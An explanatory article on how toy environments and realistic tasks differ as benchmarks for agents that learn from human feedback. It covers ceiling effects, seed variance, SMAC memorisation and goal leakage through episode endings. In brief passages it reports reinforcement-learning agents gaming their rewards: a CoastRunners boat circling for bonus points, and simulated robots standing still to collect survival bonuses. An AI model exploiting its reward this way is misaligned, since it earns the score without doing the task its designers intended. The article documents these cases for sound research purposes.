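# Toy Environments and Realistic Tasks in Evaluating Agents That Learn to Work with People

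## What is a toy environment, and what does a benchmark for agents that work with people measure?

A toy environment is a small simulated task with few states, few sensible goals and a score that a program computes. Artificial intelligence researchers have long used such tasks. In the classic blocks world, a program plans how to stack wooden blocks on a table, moving one block at a time. Later researchers used video games and simulated robots, and they also tested agents that learn from people what to do or work beside them, as in the cooking game Overcooked, where two players share a kitchen. Many of these tasks serve as benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, so researchers can use it to compare different groups' methods.

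Critics argue that toy environments give misleading results about how well an agent learns from a person or works with one. This criticism covers several different failures, and an experiment that establishes one may not settle whether the others occur. Distinguishing them requires defining some terms and describing how researchers usually test such agents.

### Agents, rewards and feedback

An *agent* is a system that observes a situation, takes an action and observes what follows, such as a program that steers a simulated robot. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks actions, such as "if the torso tips forward, push with the front leg". A *reward* is a number that scores a step, such as one point for every metre the robot moves forward. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error. The agent acts, collects rewards and changes its policy to favour actions that earned more,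 as when a program improves at the video game Pong by playing it thousands of times. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) formalises the goal of this training as finding the policy with the highest expected return. If the agent receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1.

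For many tasks, it is hard to write a good reward function. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent trained on the score of the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent learned to circle forever collecting bonus points and never finished the race.

*Imitation learning* trains an agent on demonstrations, which are recorded runs of the task by a person or a program, and uses no reward. Its simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, uses supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation. For example, a driving program would learn to predict how far a human driver turns the wheel at each bend. *Learning from human feedback* is a broader term for training on any information that people give about what they want. A person might watch two clips of a robot and pick the better one, or correct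 the robot halfway through a job. Shah and colleagues count demonstrations as feedback, but Kaufmann and colleagues leave pure imitation out of their survey because they want feedback that arrives interactively during training. The broader sense, which includes demonstrations, is more convenient for discussing benchmarks because behavioural cloning and methods that learn a reward are often tested on the same tasks.

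### The usual experiment

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used what has become the standard design. They took eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, each with a coded reward (a score computed by a program), and hid that reward from the agent. For most tasks, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description, watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on the network's output as its reward.

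A formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, links choices to rewards:

P(clip A preferred to clip B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Here R_A and R_B are the total rewards in the two clips. Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Training the network uses many recorded choices to find rewards that make those choices likely under the formula.

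At the end, the researchers graded the agent with the reward they had hidden. With 700 human comparisons, agents did nearly as well on the robotics tasks as agents trained directly on the reward. Atari was harder, but with 5,500 comparisons the agents learned a good deal on most games and matched direct training on some.

Christiano and colleagues also ran the experiments without people. A short program, called a synthetic oracle, looked up the hidden reward of both clips and always chose the clip with the higher reward. Many later studies adopted some version of this scripted teacher, and Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) give two reasons in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences. Collecting answers from real people takes too long when a researcher wants to try many candidate methods. Researchers also have nothing to grade against, because nobody has access to a real person's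 reward function. The full grid in *B-Pref* has two algorithms, four tasks and six kinds of simulated teacher, which at ten runs each comes to 480 training runs. If each run needed an hour of human answers, people would have to spend 480 hours comparing clips. With a scripted teacher, the researcher can divide the return of the agent that learned from preferences by the return of one that trained on the reward itself. A result of 1 means that hiding the reward did not reduce the agent's return.

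In this experiment, the same function supplies the oracle's answers during training and the agent's score afterwards. The score therefore measures how well a method recovers a hidden function from choices that agree with it, and how well it then acts on what it recovered. It does not by itself show whether the agent would satisfy a person. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that if a person's preferences come from the reward function, a good agent ought to earn a high total of that reward. That condition can fail even for a simulated robot. The stock rewards for these robotics tasks deduct points for large torques, which a person watching a video cannot see, so the researchers removed the deduction before they began.

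### The task, the objective and the person

A test of an agent that works with people can simplify the task, the objective and the person. The task is simpler when the agent's world has fewer situations, when the task is shorter, or when there are fewer ways to do it. The objective is simpler when a coded reward stands in for what somebody wants. A program can also replace the person, such as a scripted oracle for a teacher, a copy of the agent for a partner, or a language model for a customer.

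A small game with a scripted teacher simplifies all three at once, which makes them easy to confuse, but they vary independently. Go, Dota and StarCraft are enormous games, yet Shah and colleagues point out that each gave its agents a well-defined, programmed reward. Conversely, Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper, a simple simulated robot, to perform one backflip after another without a coded reward for a backflip. The training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and offered a video in place of a score, which weakens the evidence. Tasks within a single game can also differ in whether they have a programmed reward. The MineRL Diamond competition set Minecraft tasks with known reward functions, while its sister competition BASALT set tasks without any and left the grading to human judges.

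In the benchmark τ-bench, an agent handles airline bookings or retail orders under a company's policies. A language model plays the customer (a *user simulator*), and a program checks whether the database ends in the expected state. The task resembles real work, but the objective and the customer are artificial. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across 165 tasks, without changing the agent or the database check. The customer was still partly artificial, because the participants acted out a written instruction and had no booking of their own at stake.

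| Test | Task | Objective | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games with a synthetic oracle | Small video game | Game score, hidden during training | Program that compares hidden scores |
| Hopper backflips | Simple simulated body | Stated in words, judged from video | The researchers themselves |
| Go | Very large game | Programmed win or loss | Nobody whose wishes the agent must learn |
| τ-bench, standard form | Customer service with tools and policies | Programmed database check | Language model |
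| τ-bench with human customers | Same | Same check, with a survey added | 451 people acting out instructions |

The table also shows why complexity and realism need separate words. Complexity concerns how many situations can arise and how long the chains of decisions run. A realistic task resembles the intended use in its goals, its length and the people involved, and it need not be hard. Go is extremely complex but resembles almost nothing that a person would ask an assistant to do. Cancelling a flight for a customer who has lost the booking number might take only six messages, but it is a task an airline would want its agent to handle. If a researcher moves from a small game to a large one, keeps the coded score and the scripted teacher, and finds that the results change, the experiment provides evidence about complexity but no direct evidence about what would happen with a real person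 whose wishes nobody has coded.

τ-bench differs from the robotics tasks in another respect, which is the kind of agent under test. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agent products as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that nearly all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of language models. (They also remark that the meaning of "agent" differs from field to field, and they decline to settle it.) Many of the agents that researchers test with users in 2026 are of this type. Much of the founding evidence about toy environments, by contrast, comes from games and simulated robots. An older finding should carry over as far as its cause does. If every method reaches the maximum score, the test conceals differences between language models just as it did between robot controllers, whereas a peculiarity of one physics simulator probably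 has no counterpart in a booking system.

### Three charges against simple tests

The mildest criticism of a simple test is that it fails to separate methods. When nearly every method succeeds (a *ceiling effect*) or nearly every method fails (a *floor effect*), the scores reveal little about which method is better. A task can also be too easy because the reward that a method has to learn is too simple. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2023 check by Shin and colleagues that found many existing benchmarks for learning from stored data unsuitable for testing preference learning for this reason.

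To prove this charge, a researcher needs one test on which the methods tie and another on which they differ. The tie also has to be credible. The same algorithm can by chance score quite differently on different training runs, so a small experiment may miss a real difference. In Christiano and colleagues, each curve for human feedback shows a single run, while those for synthetic feedback average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari, so a close comparison between the two kinds of teacher is shaky. Lee and colleagues did better, running each of their two algorithms ten times and reporting the average of the middle half of the runs with a 95% confidence interval. A tie is believable if two methods have narrow intervals in nearly the same place, but wide intervals that overlap may only mean that the researchers did too few runs.

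Another criticism is that simple tests shift scores. This can be checked with a single agent, by running it under two conditions that differ in only one way. Zhou and colleagues varied the customer and found that the agent succeeded more often with simulated customers, who were more cooperative than people and gave complete information early on. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, studied the retail half of the same benchmark with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the language model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. With simulated customers, the agent's scores were too high on moderately difficult tasks and too low on hard ones, so no single correction would fix them.

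A company deciding whether an agent is ready for its customers has reason to worry about any shift in scores between a simple test and real people, but a researcher choosing between two methods may not. Suppose method A scores 80 on the simple test and method B scores 70, and with real people they score 65 and 55. Both scores on the simple test were 15 points too high, but a researcher who relied on them would still choose the better method.

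If A had dropped to 60 and B only to 65, a researcher relying on the simple test would have picked the wrong method. This is a *ranking reversal*, the most serious of the charges and the hardest to prove. Proof requires at least two methods, both tests, and a gap on each test that clearly exceeds the variation between runs. The last requirement is easy to neglect, and it matters because two equally good methods will swap places between two noisy tests about half the time by luck alone. Finding the cause also requires changing the task, the objective and the person one at a time. A reversal by itself shows only that the two tests rank the methods differently. The realistic test deserves more trust if it is closer to the intended use and its measurements are sound, and researchers have to argue for both.

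It is a warning sign when switching from human to scripted teachers changes some methods' scores more than others, even if the methods' ranking doesn't reverse. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared its own method with rivals under both kinds of teacher. One rival, PT+CQL, scored much lower with the scripted teachers, while the paper's method and another rival, PT+IQL, scored much as before. The gap between the paper's method and PT+CQL therefore depended on the kind of teacher, but the paper's method still had the best average under the scripted teachers.

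## Why do easy tasks make different algorithms look alike?

Two algorithms can tie on an easy task even though one is clearly better. Both may score near the maximum (a ceiling effect), or the task may not require the ability in which they differ.

### Ceilings and floors

Suppose agent A performs each step of a task correctly with probability 0.99, and agent B with probability 0.97. If a single mistake ruins the task and mistakes are independent, A finishes a task of n steps with probability 0.99ⁿ and B with probability 0.97ⁿ.

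| Steps in the task | A finishes | B finishes | Trials per agent needed to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | about 765 |
| 10 | 90% | 74% | about 79 |
| 50 | 61% | 22% | about 21 |
| 500 | 0.7% | almost 0% | about 1,200 |

The last column comes from a standard approximation for comparing two success rates, p and q:

trials per agent ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level (a 5% risk of reporting a difference between two equal agents) and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the real difference). For the one-step task, this gives 7.85 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 765.

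B makes three times as many mistakes per step as A in every row, but a researcher with a one-step task needs 765 trials of each agent to detect the difference, because both agents nearly always succeed (the ceiling effect). With 20 trials each, the two agents would get the same score about half the time, and B would come out ahead about one time in ten. At 500 steps both agents nearly always fail (the floor effect), and the number of trials needed rises again. A's true success rate is higher at every task length, but a researcher who runs too few trials may report a tie or the wrong winner.

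The gap is widest at about 54 steps, but that length depends on the two agents' error rates. If better training cut both rates to a tenth, the 500-step task would separate the agents better than the 50-step task. A would finish the 500-step task 61% of the time and B 22%, while their success rates on the 50-step task would both move closer to 100%. A benchmark can therefore become less informative as agents improve, even if nobody changes it. Real agents also recover from some mistakes and repeat others, so nobody can calculate the best length in advance. It helps to offer tasks of graded difficulty, as one study of imitation learning on robot arms did, so that at least one is likely to be neither too easy nor too hard to show a difference.

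### Tasks that do not require the ability

A task can also fail to distinguish between methods when scores are far from perfect. For years, researchers compared reinforcement learning algorithms on a set of locomotion tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where an agent learns to move a simple body, such as a one-legged hopper, a two-dimensional cheetah or a humanoid. The algorithms grew more complicated, and most of them trained neural networks. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, looked for the simplest method that could do these tasks.

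Their policy was linear. It multiplies each reading of the body's state by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get each control signal, with no neural network. To train it, the program makes a small random change δ to the weights M and runs the simulation, then makes the opposite change and runs it again. It does this for many random changes and moves the weights towards the versions that earned more:

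new M = M + (α / bσ) × sum of (r₊ − r₋)δ

Here r₊ and r₋ are the rewards from the two opposite changes, b is the number of changes used, σ is the standard deviation of their rewards, and α sets the step size. Rescaling the state readings to a common range and ignoring the random changes that led to the lowest rewards also helped.

This method was competitive with far more complex ones. To reach a set reward on the hopper, it needed 1,973 simulated episodes, while the best competing method in the comparison needed 8,640. On the cheetah it needed 1,707 episodes against 4,250, but on the two-legged walker it needed more, 24,000 against 14,250. These comparisons favoured random search somewhat, because Mania and colleagues took the other methods' results from other papers and chose their own settings using the same three training runs that they reported. They then did 100 fresh training runs,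 in which the method succeeded about 70% of the time on five of the six tasks but only 20% of the time on the walker.

The experiment shows that a high score on these tasks did not require a neural network, but some algorithms still scored higher than others. After ten million simulated steps on the cheetah task, Soft Actor-Critic had reached about 11,500 points and random search 5,024.

One of the tasks barely required walking. The humanoid received 5 points for every step on which it had not fallen, so standing still for 1,000 steps earned nearly 5,000 points. An earlier paper had set the threshold for success at 2,500. Mania and colleagues raised it to 6,000 and removed the bonus during training because their agents had been learning to stand still.

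The same approach also partly worked for learning from demonstrations. In *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020), linear policies performed reasonably well on the locomotion tasks but were not competitive on the four-legged ant and the humanoid within a reasonable training time. A comparison on only the simpler bodies would not have shown this weakness.

As a better first test, Mania and colleagues proposed an even simpler task, the linear quadratic regulator. In this textbook control problem, researchers can calculate the best possible result when they have the system's equations, so they can see how far a method falls short. The task clearly separated two approaches on their example, where a method that first estimated the equations from data needed orders of magnitude less data than random search. But it did not become the field's standard benchmark. According to *Deep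 Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), recent papers on continuous control were by then comparing methods on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simple robot simulations.

### StarCraft with the eyes closed

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) was a popular benchmark that was supposed to test how agents cooperate when each has only partial information. In each of its 14 small battles against the game's built-in opponent, every agent controls one soldier and sees only what is near that soldier. By 2022 the best algorithms won nearly every time on most of the battles, which left little room for their scores to differ.

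*SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) found a second problem, which is that agents could often win without seeing the battlefield. The study trained agents with two leading algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, but let each agent observe only its own identity number and the time since the battle began. Such an agent can only play back a memorised schedule of actions. On several battles the MAPPO version did as well as agents with normal sight, and on others it still won often. There were only four battles on which neither algorithm could learn a good schedule. Overall, though, agents without sight did significantly worse.

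Memorising worked because every battle began with the same soldiers in the same places, and little happened by chance afterwards. Ellis and colleagues also tried to reconstruct QMIX's learned predictions of future reward with every feature of the battle hidden. For most of a battle, the typical error was only 5–10% of the average prediction. Two algorithms could therefore differ greatly in how well they handle partial information and still score the same on such a test. Tests with unfamiliar partners can have a similar mismatch between scores and the ability being tested. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) showed that agents failed with new partners in the Button Game, even though the game requires no coordination.

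The replacement, SMACv2, draws the soldiers and their starting positions at random and gives different kinds of soldier different ranges of sight and attack. The agents without sight could not learn a good policy on any of its battles. QMIX clearly beat MAPPO on two battles, though they finished close together on most of the others. Each algorithm had only three training runs, and MAPPO was still improving on some battles when training stopped, so the lead could shrink with more training. MAPPO also tied with a variant that does not use the shared overview of the battle during training, which may mean that this difference between the methods matters little even on a harder test.

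Making the test harder also made the algorithms look alike, because they all did badly. When 20 soldiers faced 23, every algorithm had a very low win rate. Ellis and colleagues met the same problem in an extension they designed, in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to see it later. They wanted to measure how much performance drops when the other agents cannot see that enemy. With five soldiers against five the drop was small, and they suspected that the agents were too busy with basic fighting for the choice of target to matter. When they made the battle easier by adding a sixth soldier to the agents' side, the drop grew. Agents that could all see the enemy came close to solving some battles, while agents with the restriction struggled to reach even modest results.

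### Does the benchmark change which imitation method looks best?

A large study of imitation learning shows that the choice of benchmark can also change the conclusion. *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (Chen, Toyer and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an agent imitates better if its neural network also learns to summarise images. The five methods it tested gave the network extra training tasks, such as rebuilding a picture from a compressed version, recognising that two altered copies came from the same frame, or predicting the next frame. Similar tasks had greatly reduced the need for labelled examples in computer vision.

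The researchers used ten tasks. Three came from the DeepMind Control Suite and involve simple simulated bodies. Four came from Procgen, a set of video games that generate new levels, and three came from MAGICAL, where an agent moves objects around and is tested on altered versions of the task. The baseline was behavioural cloning with *image augmentation*, which means training on randomly shifted, rotated or otherwise altered copies of the images. Each result is the average of at least five training runs.

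When the agents did the extra exercises alongside imitation, the benefit depended heavily on the collection of tasks. The table counts every comparison of one method with the baseline on one task, and it counts Procgen's training and test levels separately.

| Collection | Comparisons | Method's average above the baseline | Statistically significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control Suite | 15 | 14 | 11 |
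| Procgen | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| MAGICAL | 15 | 4 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues remark that if they had used only the Control Suite, they might have wrongly concluded that representation learning usually helps behavioural cloning. They found 13 significant gains in 70 comparisons but did not adjust for the number of comparisons. At their 5% threshold, luck would produce three or four gains if no method helped. The five methods also share one baseline on each task, so a baseline score that was low by chance could make all five look good. Even so, luck is a poor explanation for why 11 of the 13 gains were in the Control Suite, which had only 15 of the 70 comparisons.

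Temporal CPC, which trains the network to match each frame with the next one, beat the baseline on a reaching task in the Control Suite, scoring 912 against 874. On a MAGICAL task in which the agent moves an object to a corner, it scored only 0.02 out of 1, while the baseline scored 0.80. The difference between the tasks may not fully explain this reversal. Only on MAGICAL did the researchers give the representation methods additional recordings of random behaviour, and this extra data may have contributed to the low score.

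Chen and colleagues also looked at which parts of the image influenced the network. In a task where a mechanical finger spins an object, the background hardly changes, and a network trained to recognise altered copies of a frame relied mainly on the moving parts. In the Procgen game CoinRun, the background shifts as the player runs, and a network trained the same way relied more on the background than on the coin and the obstacles. This training helps the network pick out whatever distinguishes one frame from another, which may not be what the player needs to see.

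### Random seeds, tuning and code

A ranking may also change between two tests for reasons unrelated to the tests. One is the *random seed*, the number that determines a program's random choices and so makes one training run differ from the next. The trials in the invented example involve two agents, A and B, that have already been trained. A researcher who ran A another thousand times would learn more about A, but nothing about the next agent that the same algorithm would produce.

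Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm, TRPO, ten times on the simulated cheetah, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and found a statistically significant difference between the groups' average learning curves. A researcher who had labelled one group "new method" could have published an improvement. Five runs was not unusually few, since all the papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018).

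Tuning can have effects just as large. Researchers must choose an algorithm's settings, such as the size of its neural network. The algorithm PPO averaged 2,201 points on the cheetah with a small network and −1,180 with a large one. Mania and colleagues changed the ranking by adding one refinement to their own method, random search. On the walker and the ant, random search was slower than an established method, natural gradients, until they began to discard the poorest random changes. That cut the walker's training from 89,600 episodes to 24,000 and put random search ahead on both tasks. A researcher who refines a new method in this way but copies the old method's scores from its original paper is partly measuring the extra effort spent on the new method.

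The effect of code is easiest to see in what looks at first like a solid reversal. Henderson and colleagues compared TRPO with another algorithm, DDPG, on several bodies:

| Body | DDPG, average and 95% interval | TRPO, average and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 5,037 (3,664 to 6,574) | 1,255 (999 to 1,464) |
| Hopper | 1,632 (607 to 2,370) | 2,965 (2,854 to 3,076) |

The intervals do not overlap on either body. The ranking may reverse on the hopper because it falls over easily and DDPG's random exploration often knocks it down, so the agent learns to survive without learning to hop well. However, both algorithms ran on default settings in one group's code. Henderson and colleagues also tried other implementations. With a large policy network, a different group's DDPG averaged 850 on the cheetah, while the original TRPO code averaged 1,791. TRPO also won on the hopper with those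 two programs, by 2,980 to 506. The reversal between cheetah and hopper therefore depends on which implementation of DDPG the researcher uses.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how often such problems mislead the field. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from those runs, as if each sample were a separate paper. A precise estimate of the median score across games required 50 to 100 runs, more than most researchers can do. Most papers used three or five. In published scores, the algorithm OTR had ranked above another, DER, but the larger sample suggested that DER may be better.

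DER had also lost to an algorithm called CURL, partly because the two were scored differently. Researchers usually report the score at the end of training, but the CURL paper used a rule based on the highest score reached. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published result. Problems also appeared outside Atari. On the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to have improved on. On Procgen, one method that its creators had presented as an improvement had only a 40–50% chance of beating its predecessor on a randomly chosen game.

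Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the average of the middle half of the scores with an interval around it, as Lee and colleagues did in *B-Pref*, because this average needs far fewer runs than the median to give a stable estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) does the same for Atari, where a few exceptional runs can raise an ordinary average.

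### What a real reversal must show

If two tests rank methods A and B in opposite orders, chance is an unlikely explanation when the 95% interval for A's lead over B is wholly above zero on one test and wholly below zero on the other. This assumes that the intervals reflect separate training runs and that the researcher did not pick this pair from dozens of others. If one interval includes zero, the second test has only failed to confirm the first.

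Confidence intervals don't account for unequal tuning, different code or different scoring rules. Both methods should get the same tuning effort and scoring rule on both tests, and the reversal should still appear with a different implementation. An explanation that predicts where the ranking will reverse next also helps.

Chen and colleagues found the clearest case in these experiments while checking their baseline. On the reaching task, behavioural cloning scored 874 with image augmentation and 452 without it. On the spinning-finger task, it scored 730 with augmentation and 940 without. Both gaps are many times larger than the variation between runs, and both versions came from the same code. Chen and colleagues believe that rotating the images lowered the score on the finger task, because the finger's angle determines the right action. Training again without the rotations would test that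 explanation. If the deficit disappeared, that would suggest the rotations were responsible rather than augmentation in general.

Both tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite and have a coded reward. Neither is more realistic, so a ranking can reverse even between two toy environments. To blame a reversal between a toy environment and a realistic task on the toy environment's lack of realism, a researcher would also have to show that rankings change less between realistic tasks.

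## How can an environment give away the goal that the agent is supposed to learn from people?

If an agent can work out what to do from the environment alone, it may score well without using the demonstrations or comparisons that people provide. A test in such an environment can separate two methods clearly and still be poor evidence that either learned from people. Shah and colleagues gave this problem as a reason for moving away from Atari games and simulated robots when they designed BASALT, the Minecraft competition with human judges.

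### Too few goals to choose from

People give an agent feedback to show it which of many possible things they want. If the environment allows only one sensible goal, the agent can work it out without feedback. In his Alignment Newsletter, Shah gives the example of Pong, where an agent either hits the ball back or dies. A Minecraft player standing in a village might want to build a house, pen in two chickens or go looking for a cave, and nothing in the game shows which.

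Shah and colleagues claim that in many Atari games, which are among the usual benchmarks, an agent that doesn't take the actions that lead to winning gets stuck or dies, and dying ends the episode (one run of the task from start to finish). An agent that learns to avoid this may end up doing what the score rewards, even if nobody has told it anything about the goal. A high score would then be weak evidence that a method learns from people, so Shah and colleagues recommend an open world with many possible goals.

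The starting point is hard to dispute, but experiments are needed to show how much the usual benchmarks give away. Shah and colleagues cite two experiments from 2018, one on a simulated robot and one on Atari. Their recommendation to abandon the old tasks also needs a further argument, because researchers could alter those tasks instead.

### A hopper that only has to stay up

The simulated robot Hopper has a torso, one leg and three motors. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, which documents the current version, an episode ends by default when the torso drops below 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Otherwise it runs for 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds.

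Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, used this task to study *adversarial imitation*. In this family of methods, a neural network called the discriminator learns to tell the demonstrator's steps from the agent's, and the agent earns more reward for steps that look like the demonstrator's. If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the demonstrator, one common reward, which the method GAIL uses, is:

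reward = −ln(1 − D)

The researchers replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that output D = 0.5 at every step. The agent received the same reward of ln 2 (about 0.693) at each step whatever it did, so the demonstrations had no influence on the agent.

A constant reward can still teach the agent something if episodes vary in length. An agent that falls at step 20 collects 20 × 0.693, or about 14, while one that stays up for all 1,000 steps collects about 693. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are about 13 and 69, so reinforcement learning still pushes the agent to stay on its foot.

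When Kostrikov and colleagues graded this agent with the environment's own reward, it scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. The environment's survival bonus is enough to explain that number. At each step, Hopper's reward is

1 for staying up + forward speed in metres per second − 0.001 × (sum of the squared motor commands)

Each command lies between −1 and 1, so the deduction can't exceed about three points in a whole episode. A hopper that stands still for 1,000 steps therefore scores almost exactly 1,000. An expert that scores 3,000 receives the same 1,000 for staying up and roughly 2,000 more for moving forward at an average of two metres per second.

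The match doesn't prove that the agent stood still, since an agent that moved at one metre per second and fell at step 500 would also earn 1,000. But Shah describes the policy as standing still, and the constant reward gave the agent a reason to stay up but none to move.

The hopper earns this score because of two features of the test. A fall ends the episode, so an agent trained on a constant reward learns to stay up. The grading reward includes a survival bonus, so staying up earns points. If the researchers had graded only the distance travelled, a standing hopper would have scored about zero. This hopper was never trained on the grading reward, unlike the humanoids that learned to stand still for a survival bonus.

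The agent also outscored behavioural cloning, which did have demonstrations. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kostrikov and colleagues kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration in their locomotion experiments to make imitation harder. They note that behavioural cloning is competitive with GAIL when it gets the full recordings.

### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

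The same thing happens with a trained discriminator if its rewards always have the same sign. After an episode ends, the agent normally receives no further reward, which is equivalent to receiving zero at every later step. A positive reward at every step therefore gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode, while a negative reward at every step gives it a reason to end the episode early.

| Reward formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Episodes it favours |
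|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Long |
| ln D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | Short |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | Depends on D |

AIRL, another adversarial method, uses the formula in the bottom row. Its rewards can be positive or negative, but most are negative early in training, when the agent performs poorly and the discriminator easily identifies its steps. Kostrikov and colleagues observe that agents then often learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

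A positive reward helps on Hopper, where longer episodes are better, but it causes problems when the agent should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues show this with a task that has only a start, a middle and a goal. The demonstrator goes from start to middle to goal, while a dawdling agent goes back from the middle to the start once before reaching the goal.

Suppose the discriminator has learned the exact frequencies of these moves. The move from start to middle makes up half of each record, so D is 1/2 and the reward is 0.69. The move from middle to goal makes up half of the demonstrator's record and a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The demonstrator never goes back, so the backward move earns zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are:

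direct route: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 ≈ 1.78

route with a loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 ≈ 2.44

The loop earns more reward than the direct route, even though the demonstrator never looped. With these rewards, the direct route would earn more only if the discount factor were below about 0.73, much lower than the 0.99 that researchers usually choose.

Kostrikov and colleagues found the same problem on a simulated robot arm. The agent had to reach one of three blocks in as few frames as possible, or push one block next to another. People recorded the demonstrations with a virtual-reality headset and a hand controller. With the positive reward, the agent failed completely despite 600 demonstrations, although the same reward formula had earned a third of the expert's score on Hopper without any demonstrations.

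Such a bias can change which method looks better. A method with positive rewards has an advantage on Hopper and a handicap on the arm, however well it learns from demonstrations. The documentation for the software library "imitation", which contains imitation and reward-learning algorithms, warns of illusory differences between algorithms, and even between two implementations of the same algorithm. It adds that an agent can solve two popular tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a hill, by learning only the sign of the reward. If this explanation is correct, the ranking of the two kinds of reward should reverse between Hopper and the arm. Researchers could test this by running both kinds on each task.

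### Learning a reward for the end of the episode

Kostrikov and colleagues corrected the bias by changing what happens after an episode ends. In the standard mathematics, the agent then enters an *absorbing state*, which it can never leave and where it earns zero. They let the discriminator learn the reward for this state instead. To do so, they added an input that equals 1 in the absorbing state and 0 everywhere else, and they included the state in the records of both the demonstrator and the agent. If r is the learned reward for the absorbing state and γ is the discount factor, the return from the final step becomes:

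reward for the final step + γr / (1 − γ)

At a discount factor of 0.99, r is multiplied by 99, so its sign matters a great deal. In the arm tasks, the demonstrators finish, so the absorbing state looks like expert behaviour and the agent has a reason to finish too. With this correction, the agent quickly learned the arm tasks from the same kind of noisy human demonstrations.

The correction also removes the effect of a constant reward. If every step, including those in the absorbing state, earns 0.693, the discounted total is 0.693 / 0.01, or about 69, no matter when the agent falls. An untrained discriminator would therefore no longer train the hopper to stay up.

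A trained discriminator can still learn the goal from the marker for the absorbing state. If the expert hopper never falls, the marker appears only in the agent's records, and the discriminator can learn from that one input that falling is bad. This information comes from whoever decided that a fall should end the episode. According to the documentation of the imitation library, adding the marker only lets different algorithms exploit the leak equally. Behavioural cloning cannot exploit it even then, because it learns from individual steps and cannot use the end of an episode. A comparison between behavioural cloning and GAIL on the ordinary Hopper therefore gives GAIL an extra source of information.

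### Altering the old tasks

A more thorough fix is to make every episode the same length. If each episode runs for 1,000 steps even when the agent falls, a constant reward of 0.693 per step gives every policy the same total of 693, so the agent learns nothing from it.

Christiano and colleagues had already noticed in 2017 that the conditions for ending an episode gave information about the task even when they hid the reward. They removed all variable-length episodes and replaced the early endings with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about from feedback. Their results on learning from comparisons therefore don't have Hopper's problem, although they used the same sort of simulated robots and Atari games that Shah and colleagues criticise.

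*seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes seals, a collection of standard tasks with such repairs already made. The collection removes hints about the reward, such as the ends of episodes or a score visible to the agent, and lets the agent observe everything the reward depends on. The repair is less complete for Atari. The games have constant-length episodes, but most still show the score on the screen, according to seals' package description, *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*.

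The imitation library goes further and stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL, AIRL or a preference-learning method on variable-length episodes. The user can override this, for example to compare fixed-length and variable-length tasks. The documentation also allows an exception when the ending reveals little about a difficult goal. If a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends when it falls over, the robot still has most of the task to learn, but the researcher should disclose that the ending gives it a hint.

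On the fixed-length Hopper, behavioural cloning averaged 1.00 over ten runs in imitation's *Benchmark Summary*, where a random agent scores 0 and the expert scores 1. GAIL averaged 0.94 and AIRL 0.92. On the ordinary Hopper, Kostrikov and colleagues had found that behavioural cloning did worse than an agent with no demonstrations. The difference could come from the fixed length or from their demonstrations, which they had thinned. Isolating the effect of the fixed length would require running the same code with the same demonstrations on both versions of the task.

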